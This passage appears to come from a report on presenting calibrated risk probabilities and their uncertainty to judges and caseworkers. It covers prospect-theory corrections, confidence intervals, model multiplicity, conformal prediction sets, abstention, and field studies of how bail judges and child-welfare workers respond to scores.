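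Fregosi and colleagues found a larger effect with labels. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and scripted advice that was right half the time, labeled with high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy improved by 20 percentage points when correct advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence, but by only two points when the labels were reversed. They call the first kind of label calibrated, although an adviser who is calibrated in the usual sense is sometimes confident and wrong. Because the experiment compares labels that reveal whether the advice is right with labels that mislead, it shows that people follow confidence labels but doesn't measure how much they would gain from a calibrated percentage.

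### Changing the number to suit the reader

If people misread calibrated probabilities in a predictable way, a designer could distort the display in the opposite direction. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried this using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people give a probability p the weight

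w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is below 1, people give too much weight to low probabilities and too little to high ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ = 0.69 for losses, which means people weight a 20% chance as if it were 26%. To correct for this, the display has to show the number that people will weight as the true probability. It would show about 13% for a true probability of 20%, and about 92% for a true probability of 80%.

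Nizri and colleagues tested this on rain forecasts and loan approvals. Ordinary calibration hardly changed the correlation between people's actions and the predictions. Adding the correction to calibrated predictions made the correlation significantly higher than with any display that lacked it. The correlation fell when participants saw the same adjusted numbers with randomised outcomes, so the spread of the numbers alone does not explain the gain. Participants' stated trust in the model was about the same for all the displays with real outcomes.

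A higher correlation does not mean better decisions, though, because a judge can respond consistently to the score and still restrict far too many people. A judge who reasons explicitly would also do worse with the correction. Suppose the judge's threshold is 15%, so that a missed arrest is about 5.7 times as bad as a needless restriction, whose harm is C. The correction would show the 1,000 people with a true rate of 20% as 13%, and the judge would release them. The total harm would be about 1,133C, compared with 800C for restricting them.

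Printing "13%" would also be dishonest, because the county would know that the figure is false for people with this score. A defendant's lawyer who counted the outcomes would find 200 arrests where the display implied 130. Judges who learned about the adjustment might correct for it, which would defeat its purpose, and they would have reason to doubt the court's other figures.

Slovic, Peters and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argue that every format influences people, so communicators should choose one likely to promote the person's welfare and leave the final choice to that person. This is a good reason to choose carefully between true formats, such as "20%" and "200 of 1,000", but it doesn't justify changing the number. The argument also fits a patient choosing a treatment better than a judge deciding about a defendant, because the judge's decision restricts someone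 else. A designer who chooses a format for its effect on release rates is therefore taking a side between defendants and possible victims.

A correction based on average behaviour would also suit some readers badly. In the 2002 survey, clinicians in the same profession responded to frequencies differently depending on where they worked. Fregosi and colleagues mention earlier research in which exaggerated confidence sometimes improved performance, but raise concerns about its transparency and about over-reliance in critical settings.

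The case for an inaccurate display is stronger in training. In the blood-cell experiment with 300 novices, only those who practised with the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated when they later worked alone. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* measures the change with a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of a blast = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

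Perfect calibration means α = 1 and β = 0, and a lower α means people's judgments are too extreme. In the cautious group, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55 after practice. When these novices gave a 90% probability of a blast, the true rate was roughly 68% before practice and roughly 77% afterwards, so they were still overconfident, but less than before.

Novices probably learned less from the properly calibrated display because such an accurate classifier should usually give probabilities near 0% or 100%. A perfect classifier would show only 0% and 100%, which amounts to telling learners the right answer, and earlier studies found that this feedback doesn't improve their calibration. The cautious display gave novices examples of moderate confidence to imitate. The benefit appeared in a later test without the classifier, so it doesn't support showing altered probabilities for real decisions. A county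 could train judges on past cases with deliberately cautious forecasts, tell them the forecasts are cautious, and show calibrated scores in court.

### When a language model puts its confidence into words

Language models often express their confidence in prose, so readers have to guess the probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be correct. People's estimates had a much higher expected calibration error than the model's internal confidence, for several models and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The explanations did not convey useful information that the models had about their own reliability.

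Asking a model for a percentage doesn't necessarily help. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models of three to nine billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The probabilities that the same models assigned to possible next words distinguished right answers from wrong ones substantially better. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's internal signal of how likely it is to be right is separate from the signal behind the confidence it states. Today's leading models are far larger, so these rates may not apply to them.

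Suppose the county used a language model to summarise case files, and the model described nearly every claim about a defendant's history as "almost certain". A clerk could check 500 of these claims against the records, find that 400 were correct, and replace the phrase with "80%". This would fix the calibration, but it would not help the judge decide which claims to check, because nearly all of them would have the same number. For that, the county would need a measure that varies with how reliable the model is on each claim, such as the model's internal probabilities, and would have to calibrate it against checked claims before showing it to anyone.

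## Showing how uncertain the probability itself is

A county that has decided to present the chance of a new arrest as "20% (200 of 1,000 people with this score)" still has to decide whether to show how far off the 20% could be. Even if the county knew that the true rate was exactly 20%, nobody could say whether this person would be arrested again. Statisticians call that uncertainty aleatoric, and they call uncertainty about the rate itself epistemic. More data can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

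Uncertainty from small samples is the easiest kind to measure. With 200 arrests in 1,000 cases, the true rate is probably between 18% and 23%. Among the 15 people who had a job and had recently moved, the rate was also 20%, but the range was 7% to 45%.

Other sources of doubt don't show up in such a range. Part of the record may be missing. Suppose the person's former home state hasn't sent its court records, and the tool would give 15% to someone who missed no court dates there and 35% to someone who missed any. If three quarters of such people missed none, 20% is the correct average, although a complete record would never produce that score. The person may also be unlike those in the tool's data, such as an 80-year-old scored by a tool that relies on records of much younger people. And another team with the same files might have built an equally accurate model that gives this person 27%.

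An interval based on counts can therefore be narrow and still miss the true rate. For the highest PSA score in New Mexico, chance accounts for an error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, but the borrowed rate was off by almost 13 points.

### When the doubt should change a decision

The width of the range makes no difference to a judge who minimises expected loss and has to decide now. If a missed arrest carries a loss of B and the probability p could have several values, the expected loss from release is the average of p × B, which is B times the average p. Such a judge would therefore make the same choice with a well-supported 20% as with a shaky 20%.

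*From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) describes two sisters who bet on whether a penny drawn from a jar came from the Denver mint. A ticket pays a dollar if it did. After more than 100 draws from one jar, one sister is 95% sure that between 16% and 24% of its pennies are from Denver. She still needs a single price for the next ticket, and the best price is her best estimate of the proportion from Denver, however wide the range around it.

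A small sample does affect the best estimate. The other sister, Mary, has seen no Denver pennies in 11 draws from the first jar, but she prices that ticket at about 4 cents rather than zero because she adds half a penny to the count for each mint. Kathy also knows that Denver pennies became rarer over the years, so she uses the results from all nine jars to estimate each one. A county can similarly use data from neighbouring scores to estimate the rate for a score with few cases.

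Uncertainty about a probability matters when the judge can find out more. Suppose a needless restriction does harm C and a missed arrest does three times as much, so the threshold for restriction is 25%. If a person's out-of-state records are missing and the estimated risk is 20%, the judge releases them. If the judge gets the records first, a quarter of the people in this position turn out to have a 35% risk and the rest a 15% risk. Restricting the higher-risk group reduces expected harm by 0.4C each, or 0.1C averaged over everyone in this position, so waiting for the records is sensible only if the delay does less harm than that. The records are worth nothing to a judge with a 10% threshold, who would restrict the person at either 15% or 35%.

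When two actions are nearly tied, a small change in the estimate can reverse the choice. The judge then loses little by picking the action that is easier to undo, such as release with an early review. Hullman and colleagues mention that a doctor could instead vary the advice given to similar patients so that errors in both directions balance out. A court could hardly do this, because it would mean deliberately treating people with identical records differently.

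Some decision-makers prefer to limit the worst plausible loss instead of the expected loss, so the width of the range matters to them even if they can learn nothing more. Suppose B = 2.5C. For the person with 1,000 similar cases, releasing has a worst plausible loss of 0.23 × 2.5C, or about 0.58C, and restricting has one of 0.82C, so the judge releases them. For someone whose 20% comes from 15 cases, the figures are 1.13C for releasing and 0.93C for restricting, so the judge restricts them. Both people have the same score, but the second loses their freedom because the county has few records of people like them, which is hard to justify to that person.

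### Margins of error for one person

In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* that tools for predicting violence are nearly useless for individuals. One of their examples was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 35% of 116 people had committed further violence. Hart, Michie and Cooke gave 95% confidence intervals of 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual, and called results with such margins "virtually meaningless".

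Both intervals come from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For an observed share p among n people, it gives

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

With n = 116, the calculation gives an interval for the group. To get an interval for an individual, Hart and colleagues kept p at 35% and set n to 1. By this method, the county's 20% would have an interval of 1% to 87%, and no amount of data could narrow it because n would always be 1.

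Mossman objects that setting n to 1 discards everything learned from the other 115 people. It also treats 35% as the violent proportion of a sample of one person, when that proportion could only be 0% or 100%. Hart and colleagues had illustrated their method with a card game that a player wins unless the card is a diamond. They gave the chance of winning a single deal as 75%, with a margin of 12% to 99%. But the chance is known to be exactly 75%, because a quarter of the deck is diamonds. The formula treats uncertainty about which card will be dealt as uncertainty about the probability.

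Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, trace the confusion to four quantities that people call "risk" or treat as the same.

| Quantity | For the person with the 20% score | What more cases of the same kind would add |
|---|---|---|
| Group risk | The long-run arrest rate among everyone with this score | A narrower confidence interval |
| Individualised risk | The same rate, used as the best guess for this person | A narrower confidence interval |
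| Individual risk | The person's own chance, which may differ from the group's | Nothing, without data or assumptions about how members of the group differ |
| Outcome | A new arrest or none | Almost nothing |

A confidence interval covers a fixed but unknown rate, and quadrupling the sample roughly halves its width. A prediction interval covers the next observation and hardly shrinks with more data. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 20% chance, a 95% prediction interval must include both "arrest" and "no arrest", so the judge learns nothing new from it. Tools of this kind produce individualised risks, so the relevant margin is the confidence interval for the group.

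Hart and Cooke tried again in 2013 with a standard statistical model of 90 sex offenders, and found that the intervals for different people overlapped almost completely. Imrey and Dawid reply that these are genuine confidence intervals for people who share a score, and that they are wide because the sample is small. Hart and colleagues had treated each of the nine violence categories in isolation and judged only three levels to be distinguishable. Imrey and Dawid also reanalysed these categories, using a model that includes the steady rise across them, and distinguished five levels by the same criterion.

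Imrey and Dawid have the stronger technical argument. Hart and colleagues are right that nobody can predict what one person will do from a probability of 35%, but decisions rarely require such a prediction. Imrey and Dawid point out that someone told of a 50% chance of an attempted murder next week would at least consider intervening. In Mossman's example, a man of 50 who learns that half of the people with his diagnosis die within five years would surely reconsider buying an annuity that starts at 65. Neither Mossman nor Imrey and Dawid argue that courts should detain people on the basis of these tools. Mossman warns that the rate attached to a score differs from place to place, which is a better reason for doubt than the 3% to 91% range.

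Doctors who use risk calculators face a similar problem. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2025) covers why and how to quantify this uncertainty, and the difficulties of doing so. A common method is the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the original records, allowing repeats, then refits the model and notes its prediction for the patient. After a few hundred repetitions, the spread of the predictions shows how much the estimate depends on which people happened to be in the data. The spread is usually wider for patients with unusual combinations of features. It gives a margin for the individual patient's risk, but leaves out any error that all the refitted models share, such as one caused by outdated records.

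### Equally accurate models that disagree

Developers can build many models from the same records that are about equally accurate, and the choice between them can determine how a person is classified. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies this with data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi estimates whether someone will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release.

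They trained simple points-based models on earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. They found 78 models whose training error was within about one percentage point of the best they had found and whose error rates were similarly even across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts. But two models picked at random made the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. Most differences were for people close to the cutoff between the two predictions.

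Models with similar accuracy don't necessarily agree this much. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Suppose 27 of the 78 models were wrong about each person. Every model could then have an error rate of about 35%, but 1,377 of the 3,003 pairs would disagree about each person, so agreement would be only 54%. Singh and Castillo prove that spreading the errors evenly like this gives the lowest possible agreement. Their 91% agreement means the models mostly made mistakes about the same people, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a prediction is right.

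Singh and Castillo propose resolving the disagreements by giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models produces, based on the legal principle of deciding in favour of the accused when in doubt. Prisoners usually can't see the formula and have no way to find an equally good model that would have given them a lower risk. Under this rule, they benefit from such a model without having to appeal. The table shows Singh and Castillo's test results as errors per 1,000 people released.

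| Method | Wrongly predicted to reoffend | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as currently used | 37 | 244 |
| Single points-based model | 305 | 49 |
| Lowest risk among 78 models | 197 | 90 |

Compared with the single model, the lowest-risk rule wrongly predicts reoffending for 108 fewer people but misses 41 more reoffenders. It is better than the single model unless a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong prediction of reoffending. It is better than RisCanvi if a miss is at least slightly worse than a wrong prediction of reoffending. Choosing the rule therefore involves the same kind of value judgment as choosing a threshold. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the harm to public safety.

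Taking the lowest score from the 78 models may succeed partly because it corrects a bias in the training data. For the years 2015 to 2018, the training data could include people who had already reoffended but not those who might still do so within five years, so about 55% of the people in it had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data. Models trained on such data tend to predict too much reoffending, and taking the lowest score offsets this. A single model with a higher threshold would also offset it, so the 78 models should be compared with one before they are credited with the improvement.

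The rule is also a poor way to produce a number for a judge. If the models' estimates for someone range from 14% to 27%, the rule reports 14%, which is not a calibrated probability and can only fall as developers add more models. A judge who already uses a high threshold to give defendants the benefit of the doubt would then give it twice. The county could instead show the calibrated 20% and add that estimates from equally accurate models range from 14% to 27%.

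### Conformal prediction, step by step

When the outcome has several categories, developers can show a prediction set, a list of outcomes built to contain the true one at a stated average rate. The usual method is split conformal prediction. Suppose the county has a model that gives probabilities for three outcomes: no problem, a missed court date without a new arrest, and a new arrest. The county wants sets that contain the true outcome 80% of the time.

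1. Train the model on some past cases and set others aside. This example sets aside nine, although a county should use hundreds.
2. Give each of the nine a "nonconformity" score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave 75% to "no problem" and there was no problem, the score is 0.25.
3. Sort the scores. Suppose they are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85.
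4. Multiply the target rate by one more than the number of cases and round up. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.70.
5. For a new person, list every outcome whose score would be 0.70 or less, meaning every outcome with a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives the new person a 45% chance of no problem, 35% of a missed court date and 20% of a new arrest, the set is "no problem or missed court date".

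The method works even if the model's probabilities are poor, as long as the old and new cases are exchangeable. A poor model mainly makes the sets larger. Exchangeability means that the new person's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight.

In this example, the set leaves out a new arrest, which has a 20% chance and is probably the outcome the judge is most worried about. Raising the target to 90% moves the cut-off to 0.85, and the set then lists all three outcomes. With only two outcomes, sets can be even less useful. If a tool assigns 1,000 people a calibrated 20% risk of a new arrest, their 90% sets are all "arrest or no arrest" and their 75% sets are all "no arrest", so the judge can't recover the 20% from either.

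The stated rate, called coverage, is also an average over people and over the choice of set-aside cases, so it does not guarantee the same rate for this particular case. Suppose 90% sets contain the true outcome for 837 of 900 people with ordinary records (93%) and 63 of 100 people with unusual ones (63%). The overall rate is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes wrongly call such sets "personalized". Nobody can guarantee coverage for every possible record without making assumptions about the data. Developers can aim for the stated rate within chosen groups, but they need more data.

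### What a reviewer can do with a set

A calibrated probability can go straight into the threshold formula, but a set of possible outcomes doesn't show which outcome is more likely. Hullman and colleagues therefore find no single best way to use a set to minimise expected loss, and they describe several strategies. The table applies two of them to the set "no problem or missed court date", for a judge who started with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%.

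| What the judge does | No problem | Missed date | New arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the set | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Trusts the set 80% and keeps the earlier proportions within it | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| Treats the listed outcomes as equally likely and rules out the rest | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Being 80% confident in this set is a mistake, because the coverage doesn't apply to this particular set. Ruling out an arrest is a worse mistake. A judge who knew how often each outcome had followed this set in the past could do better, but would in effect be using calibrated probabilities. Other reviewers may extend the set to outcomes that resemble the listed ones, or use it to decide what to investigate first. The last use makes sense for a doctor who can't test for hundreds of diseases. Clinicians interviewed in a 2022 study described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment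 dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

A cautious reviewer can choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. Simeone proves that someone who wants the best result they can guarantee with, say, 80% probability can do as well with a suitable set as with the probabilities. The set must have 80% coverage for the particular case, and its designer must take into account how bad that person considers each possible result. Conformal prediction normally guarantees coverage only on average across cases, and a weaker version of the result holds there.

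### Experiments with sets and displayed uncertainty

Few experiments have tested how people use prediction sets, and those that Hullman and colleagues discuss mostly involve labelling images. In one, people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set. Restricting people to a set can therefore prevent some mistakes, but a court can't forbid a judge to consider an outcome. In another, with roughly 1,000 possible labels, some participants settled on a label and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow their options from the start. A judge considering two or three outcomes needs a shortlist much less.

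In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to make yes-or-no judgments about 40 individuals each, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some had no help, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw both the prediction and the model's uncertainty. Adding the uncertainty made people more accurate than showing the prediction alone, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. In a second experiment, several ways of drawing the uncertainty worked about equally well.

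The gain is probably larger than a real tool would achieve. Marusich and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by adding small random changes to each record and seeing how the prediction varied. They used the correct answers to make sure the estimates were good, and they acknowledge that estimating uncertainty this way without the answers would be "reckless and naive". Participants also learned after each judgment whether they had been right, which judges rarely do.

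McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, found a less encouraging effect. They asked 95 people to estimate the rents of apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's estimate. Participants who also saw a curve of the model's uncertainty moved their estimates closer to the model's than those who saw only the number. This happened with narrow, wide and lopsided curves, and even with two-peaked curves, where the model's estimate fell in the dip between the peaks and was one of the less likely rents. Participants apparently took any curve as a reason to trust the model.

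The experiment can't show whether this extra trust made people more accurate. McGrath and colleagues drew the curves by hand and treated the model's estimate as the true rent when awarding bonuses, so agreeing with the model always counted as correct. They also describe earlier studies with mixed results. In a game about when to salt icy roads, adding error bars to a snow forecast raised players' profits, but adding explicit probabilities didn't raise them further. In another study, intervals increased people's trust only when the task left them enough attention.

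For the county, these results favour a short statement of the range and the reason for it, rather than a detailed curve. They also mean that any test of the display has to include cases where the model is wrong or its estimate is very uncertain. If judges follow the model just as closely in those cases, the display is persuading them without helping them tell when to rely on it.

### When a tool should give no score

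A tool can also abstain by giving no score and leaving the case to somebody else. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) describes an automated system that can treat a claim as true, treat it as false or pass it to a slower procedure. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 100, and passing the claim on carries a penalty of 45. The expected penalty for treating the claim as true or false is 100 times the chance of being wrong, so the system should use the slower procedure when the claim's probability of being true is between 45% and 55%.

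That rule suits a system that acts alone. A tool that informs a judge should withhold a score only when there is doubt about the figure, not merely because the score is close to 50%. Where the base rate is 20%, a well-supported score of 50% is very informative.

The county has the clearest reason to withhold a probability when a person is unlike anyone in the tool's data, such as a 15-year-old when all the records concern adults. A missing record is also a good reason if it could move the score across a threshold that judges use and nobody can obtain it in time. Even then, the county can often show the alternatives, such as "15% if there were no missed court dates in the other state, 35% if there were any". Having few similar cases is a weaker reason, because the county can use the rate for a larger group. For example, a judge who can't rely on a rate from 15 people can still use the 20%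 rate from all 1,000.

Abstaining has drawbacks that Porcedda's fixed 45 hides. Simeone suggests that a system's overall performance should include the results of the decisions it abstains from. Withholding a score could lead to more mistakes if the judge predicts worse than the tool, as most of Angelova and colleagues' bail judges did. If the court waits for more information, the person may stay in jail in the meantime. The tool will also abstain mainly on people with unusual or incomplete records, such as recent arrivals from another state or country, and a judge may take a missing score as a warning. The county should therefore decide in advance which reasons justify abstaining and print the one that applies, such as "No score: out-of-state court records are missing".

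## What reviewers do when they are given a score

An accurate, readable score can still change decisions in ways nobody planned. Seeing 20% may correct a judge's mistaken guess about the risk, which is why the county bought the tool. It may also make the judge worry more about a new arrest and less about what a restriction does to the person. That would lower the judge's threshold for imposing a restriction, even though nobody had argued for lowering it.

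### Better estimates and heavier weights

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tried to separate these two effects in an online experiment with 2,140 members of the public. About half decided whether to detain defendants before trial. The others decided on government home improvement loans, which exist to help people who can't get affordable loans from banks. Everyone read short profiles of the defendants or borrowers, and some also saw a model's risk estimate, in steps of 10%, with no recommendation.

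A quarter of the participants only estimated risks and the rest only made decisions, because asking people for an estimate would have drawn their attention to risk before they decided. For each profile, the researchers used the average estimate from people who had the same information as a proxy for what the deciders believed.

| | Detention, no score | Detention, with score | Loans, no score | Loans, with score |
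|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Share detained or refused | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Share detained or refused at an estimate of 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| Estimate at which half are detained or refused | 46% | 45% | 69% | 52% |

The last two rows come from the curves that Green and Chen fitted to the decisions. In the loan task, the score lowered people's estimates by 14 points, yet they refused slightly more loans. According to Green and Chen's simulations, refusals would have fallen to about 15% if only the estimates had changed. The halfway point fell from 69% to 52%. If the halfway point is read as a threshold, participants treated a default as less than half as bad as a needless refusal without the score, and as almost equally bad with it. Few applicants had estimates that high, so these ratios are rough.

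In the detention task, the halfway point hardly moved, but decisions followed estimated risk more closely. Detention fell by about six percentage points at an estimate of 30% and rose by about nine at 60%, which is closer to how someone with a fixed threshold would decide. The simulations suggest that this change in weighting reduced detention for both Black and white defendants. The reduction was smaller for Black defendants, whose estimated risks were higher on average, so the gap between the two groups widened by 1.9 points.

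The loan result may have a less worrying explanation. People who don't know how often borrowers default may put a risky applicant's chance of default at 40%. After seeing a score of 20%, they lower their estimate but still think the applicant is risky compared with the others, so they make the same decision. Green and Chen's method would count this as greater caution. The refusal rate barely moved, which fits this explanation. Part of the detention result could also come from the method. People who see the same score probably agree more about the risk, so the group's average is closer to what each person believed.

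Participants also had no training, held no hearing and answered to nobody. But professionals react to scores too. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. The experiment didn't measure the judges' own estimates of risk, so it can't show whether the assessment changed those estimates or how much weight the judges gave to risk.

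### Adding a recommendation in Kentucky

Many courts show judges a recommendation as well as a score, and a change in Kentucky law gives a rare chance to measure the effect of adding the recommendation. Judges there set bail by telephone, usually within a few minutes of hearing about the case from a court officer. The officer could tell them whether a points-based tool rated the person as low, moderate or high risk. A law that took effect in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The tool stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk".

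*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) analysed about 131,000 bail decisions. High-risk cases received no recommendation, so they indicate how decisions would have changed without one. Compared with those cases, release without money bail rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases, which did receive one.

The recommendation accounts for only part of this, because the law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had been optional. Albright therefore compared how much judges' decisions jumped, before and after the law, at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The comparison implies that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30–40%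 for people near the boundary between moderate and high risk. These are relative increases, so from 32%, the rate across all cases before the law, a 35% increase would be about 11 percentage points.

A second check was limited to people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about these defendants from a "low" label, yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

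Albright's explanation is that voters and newspapers may blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but the legislature takes part of the blame if it recommended the release. In the threshold formula, the recommendation lowers B, which is how bad a missed arrest is for the judge. A judge who treats a missed arrest as six times as bad as a needless restriction has a threshold of 14%, and restricts the person with the 20% score. If the recommendation halves the weight of a missed arrest, the threshold rises to 25% and the judge releases the same person.

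The results fit this account but don't prove it. Albright tests it against the idea that recommendations only convey predictions, and the data rule that idea out fairly well. But judges may also have complied because the legislature had told them what it wanted, or because agreeing took less effort than giving a reason.

Whoever sets the recommendation has real power over decisions. Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail in 90% of cases, although judges had been granting it in only 32%. Matching the judges' existing practice would have meant recommending it only for scores below 4 points, instead of below 14. The legislators at least chose their cut-off openly and answer to voters for it.

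### What caseworkers do with a middling score

Field data usually record what reviewers decided but not what they said about the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams access to a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. These teams opened the score after discussing the report.

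When a score matched their decision, caseworkers said so and moved on, and none of them questioned it. They dismissed scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores "useless". When a score clearly contradicted their decision, they usually found reasons to discount it. Only two decisions changed, after scores of 16 and 20, and both times the team moved towards investigating. Across the reports, scores and decisions had no detectable association.

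Some reasons for discounting scores were good. The tool used only past records, so it couldn't take account of an injury described in the new report or a divorce that had set off a parent's drinking. Others were guesses about how the tool worked. Caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the tool didn't use criminal records. Someone who wrongly believes that a score already includes a drink-driving conviction may leave the conviction out, which is the opposite mistake to counting it twice.

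The caseworkers were partly right about middling scores, because a score equal to the base rate doesn't change the odds. In the invented county, where the base rate is 20%, a 20% score means only that this person's record carries an average risk. But a judge can still base a decision on an average risk if it is well above or below the judge's threshold.

The 1-to-20 scale probably made matters worse, because a number near the middle looks like even odds. In Douglas County, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those with a 20 had only a 35% chance. One team found a score of 8 as inconclusive as their own discussion, although it meant removal was very unlikely. The screen also showed the percentages, but the caseworkers talked only about the 1-to-20 scores. A county that wants reviewers to use a probability should make it the most prominent number on the screen.

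A report can deserve investigation even when the chance of removal is low, so the caseworkers had another reason not to follow the score mechanically. They were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them. Eiermann and colleagues cite a larger randomised trial of the same tool, in which workers who saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports.

### Judges who cite scores when it suits them

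For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts, who gave similar accounts. One found scores most useful when they were "either really high or really low". Several relied on scores more when they were short of time. One judge described hurrying into court without having read anything, opening the file and going straight to the score.

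Judges were more willing to set scores aside when they had strong views about the charge. One dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score who had carried a gun with an extended magazine. Both overrides used facts about the current case, and the second may have drawn on useful information that the score lacked. But the judges also said they adjusted scores based on their moral reactions to particular charges, and those reactions may not predict much.

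Judges used scores to defend decisions as well as to make them. In many hearings that Esthappan observed, the judge began by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided the court's decisions. When a score went against their decision, judges began their reasons with "despite" the score. One judge admitted citing a favourable score to justify a release that the victim opposed, which is close to what Albright's blame explanation predicts.

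Judges need this protection mainly when they release someone. A judge who releases someone despite a high score may end up in the newspaper if that person is arrested. Detaining someone despite a low score carries no such risk, because nobody can observe what that person would have done after release. Esthappan's interviews suggest that a judge's stated reason for following a score is sometimes only the most defensible one. But the interviews can't show how often fear of publicity decides a case, and judges may misremember their reasons or make them sound better.

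### A trial in Dane County

Changed decisions matter to defendants and the public only if they change what happens next. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, followed cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, for two years. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners and the lawyers on both sides saw PSA scores and a recommendation in a random half of first hearings. The commissioners chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment for release.

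The PSA moved decisions modestly in the direction it recommended. These were the differences for people with a new-arrest score of 5, the second highest:

| Decision | PSA shown | PSA not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

Showing commissioners the PSA did not detectably improve or worsen outcomes. Across all cases, 28% of people had a new arrest when commissioners saw the PSA and 27% when they didn't, a difference that chance can explain. Danser and colleagues also found no significant change in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

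They offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the scores separated people poorly. For example, the rate of missed court dates was surprisingly similar across the scores. The second is that bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would offend or miss court after a signature bond but not after bail.

If the second explanation is right, it nearly guarantees the result. Among 1,000 people with a score of 5, showing the PSA led to about 130 more cash bail orders. If 5% of those 130 people respond to bail, the extra orders prevent six or seven arrests, a change of less than one percentage point. More lenient decisions for people with low scores could cancel that reduction. Even a perfectly accurate score would have helped very little, because commissioners could only use it to target an intervention that rarely worked.

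If the 5% estimate is right, bail prevents an arrest in at most one case in 20, so imposing it on a randomly chosen defendant is worthwhile only if an arrest is more than 20 times as bad as bail. Dane County would probably gain more from a better way to prevent arrests than from a more accurate score.

### Less cash bail in Utah

Judges disagreed with the PSA more often in the Utah trial that Imai and colleagues used to study triage scores. Judges who didn't see the PSA set cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% for judges who saw it. When the PSA recommended release, judges set cash bail in about 80% of cases without it and 72% with it. Judges who are free to reject a recommendation to release may therefore reject it most of the time and still be influenced by it.

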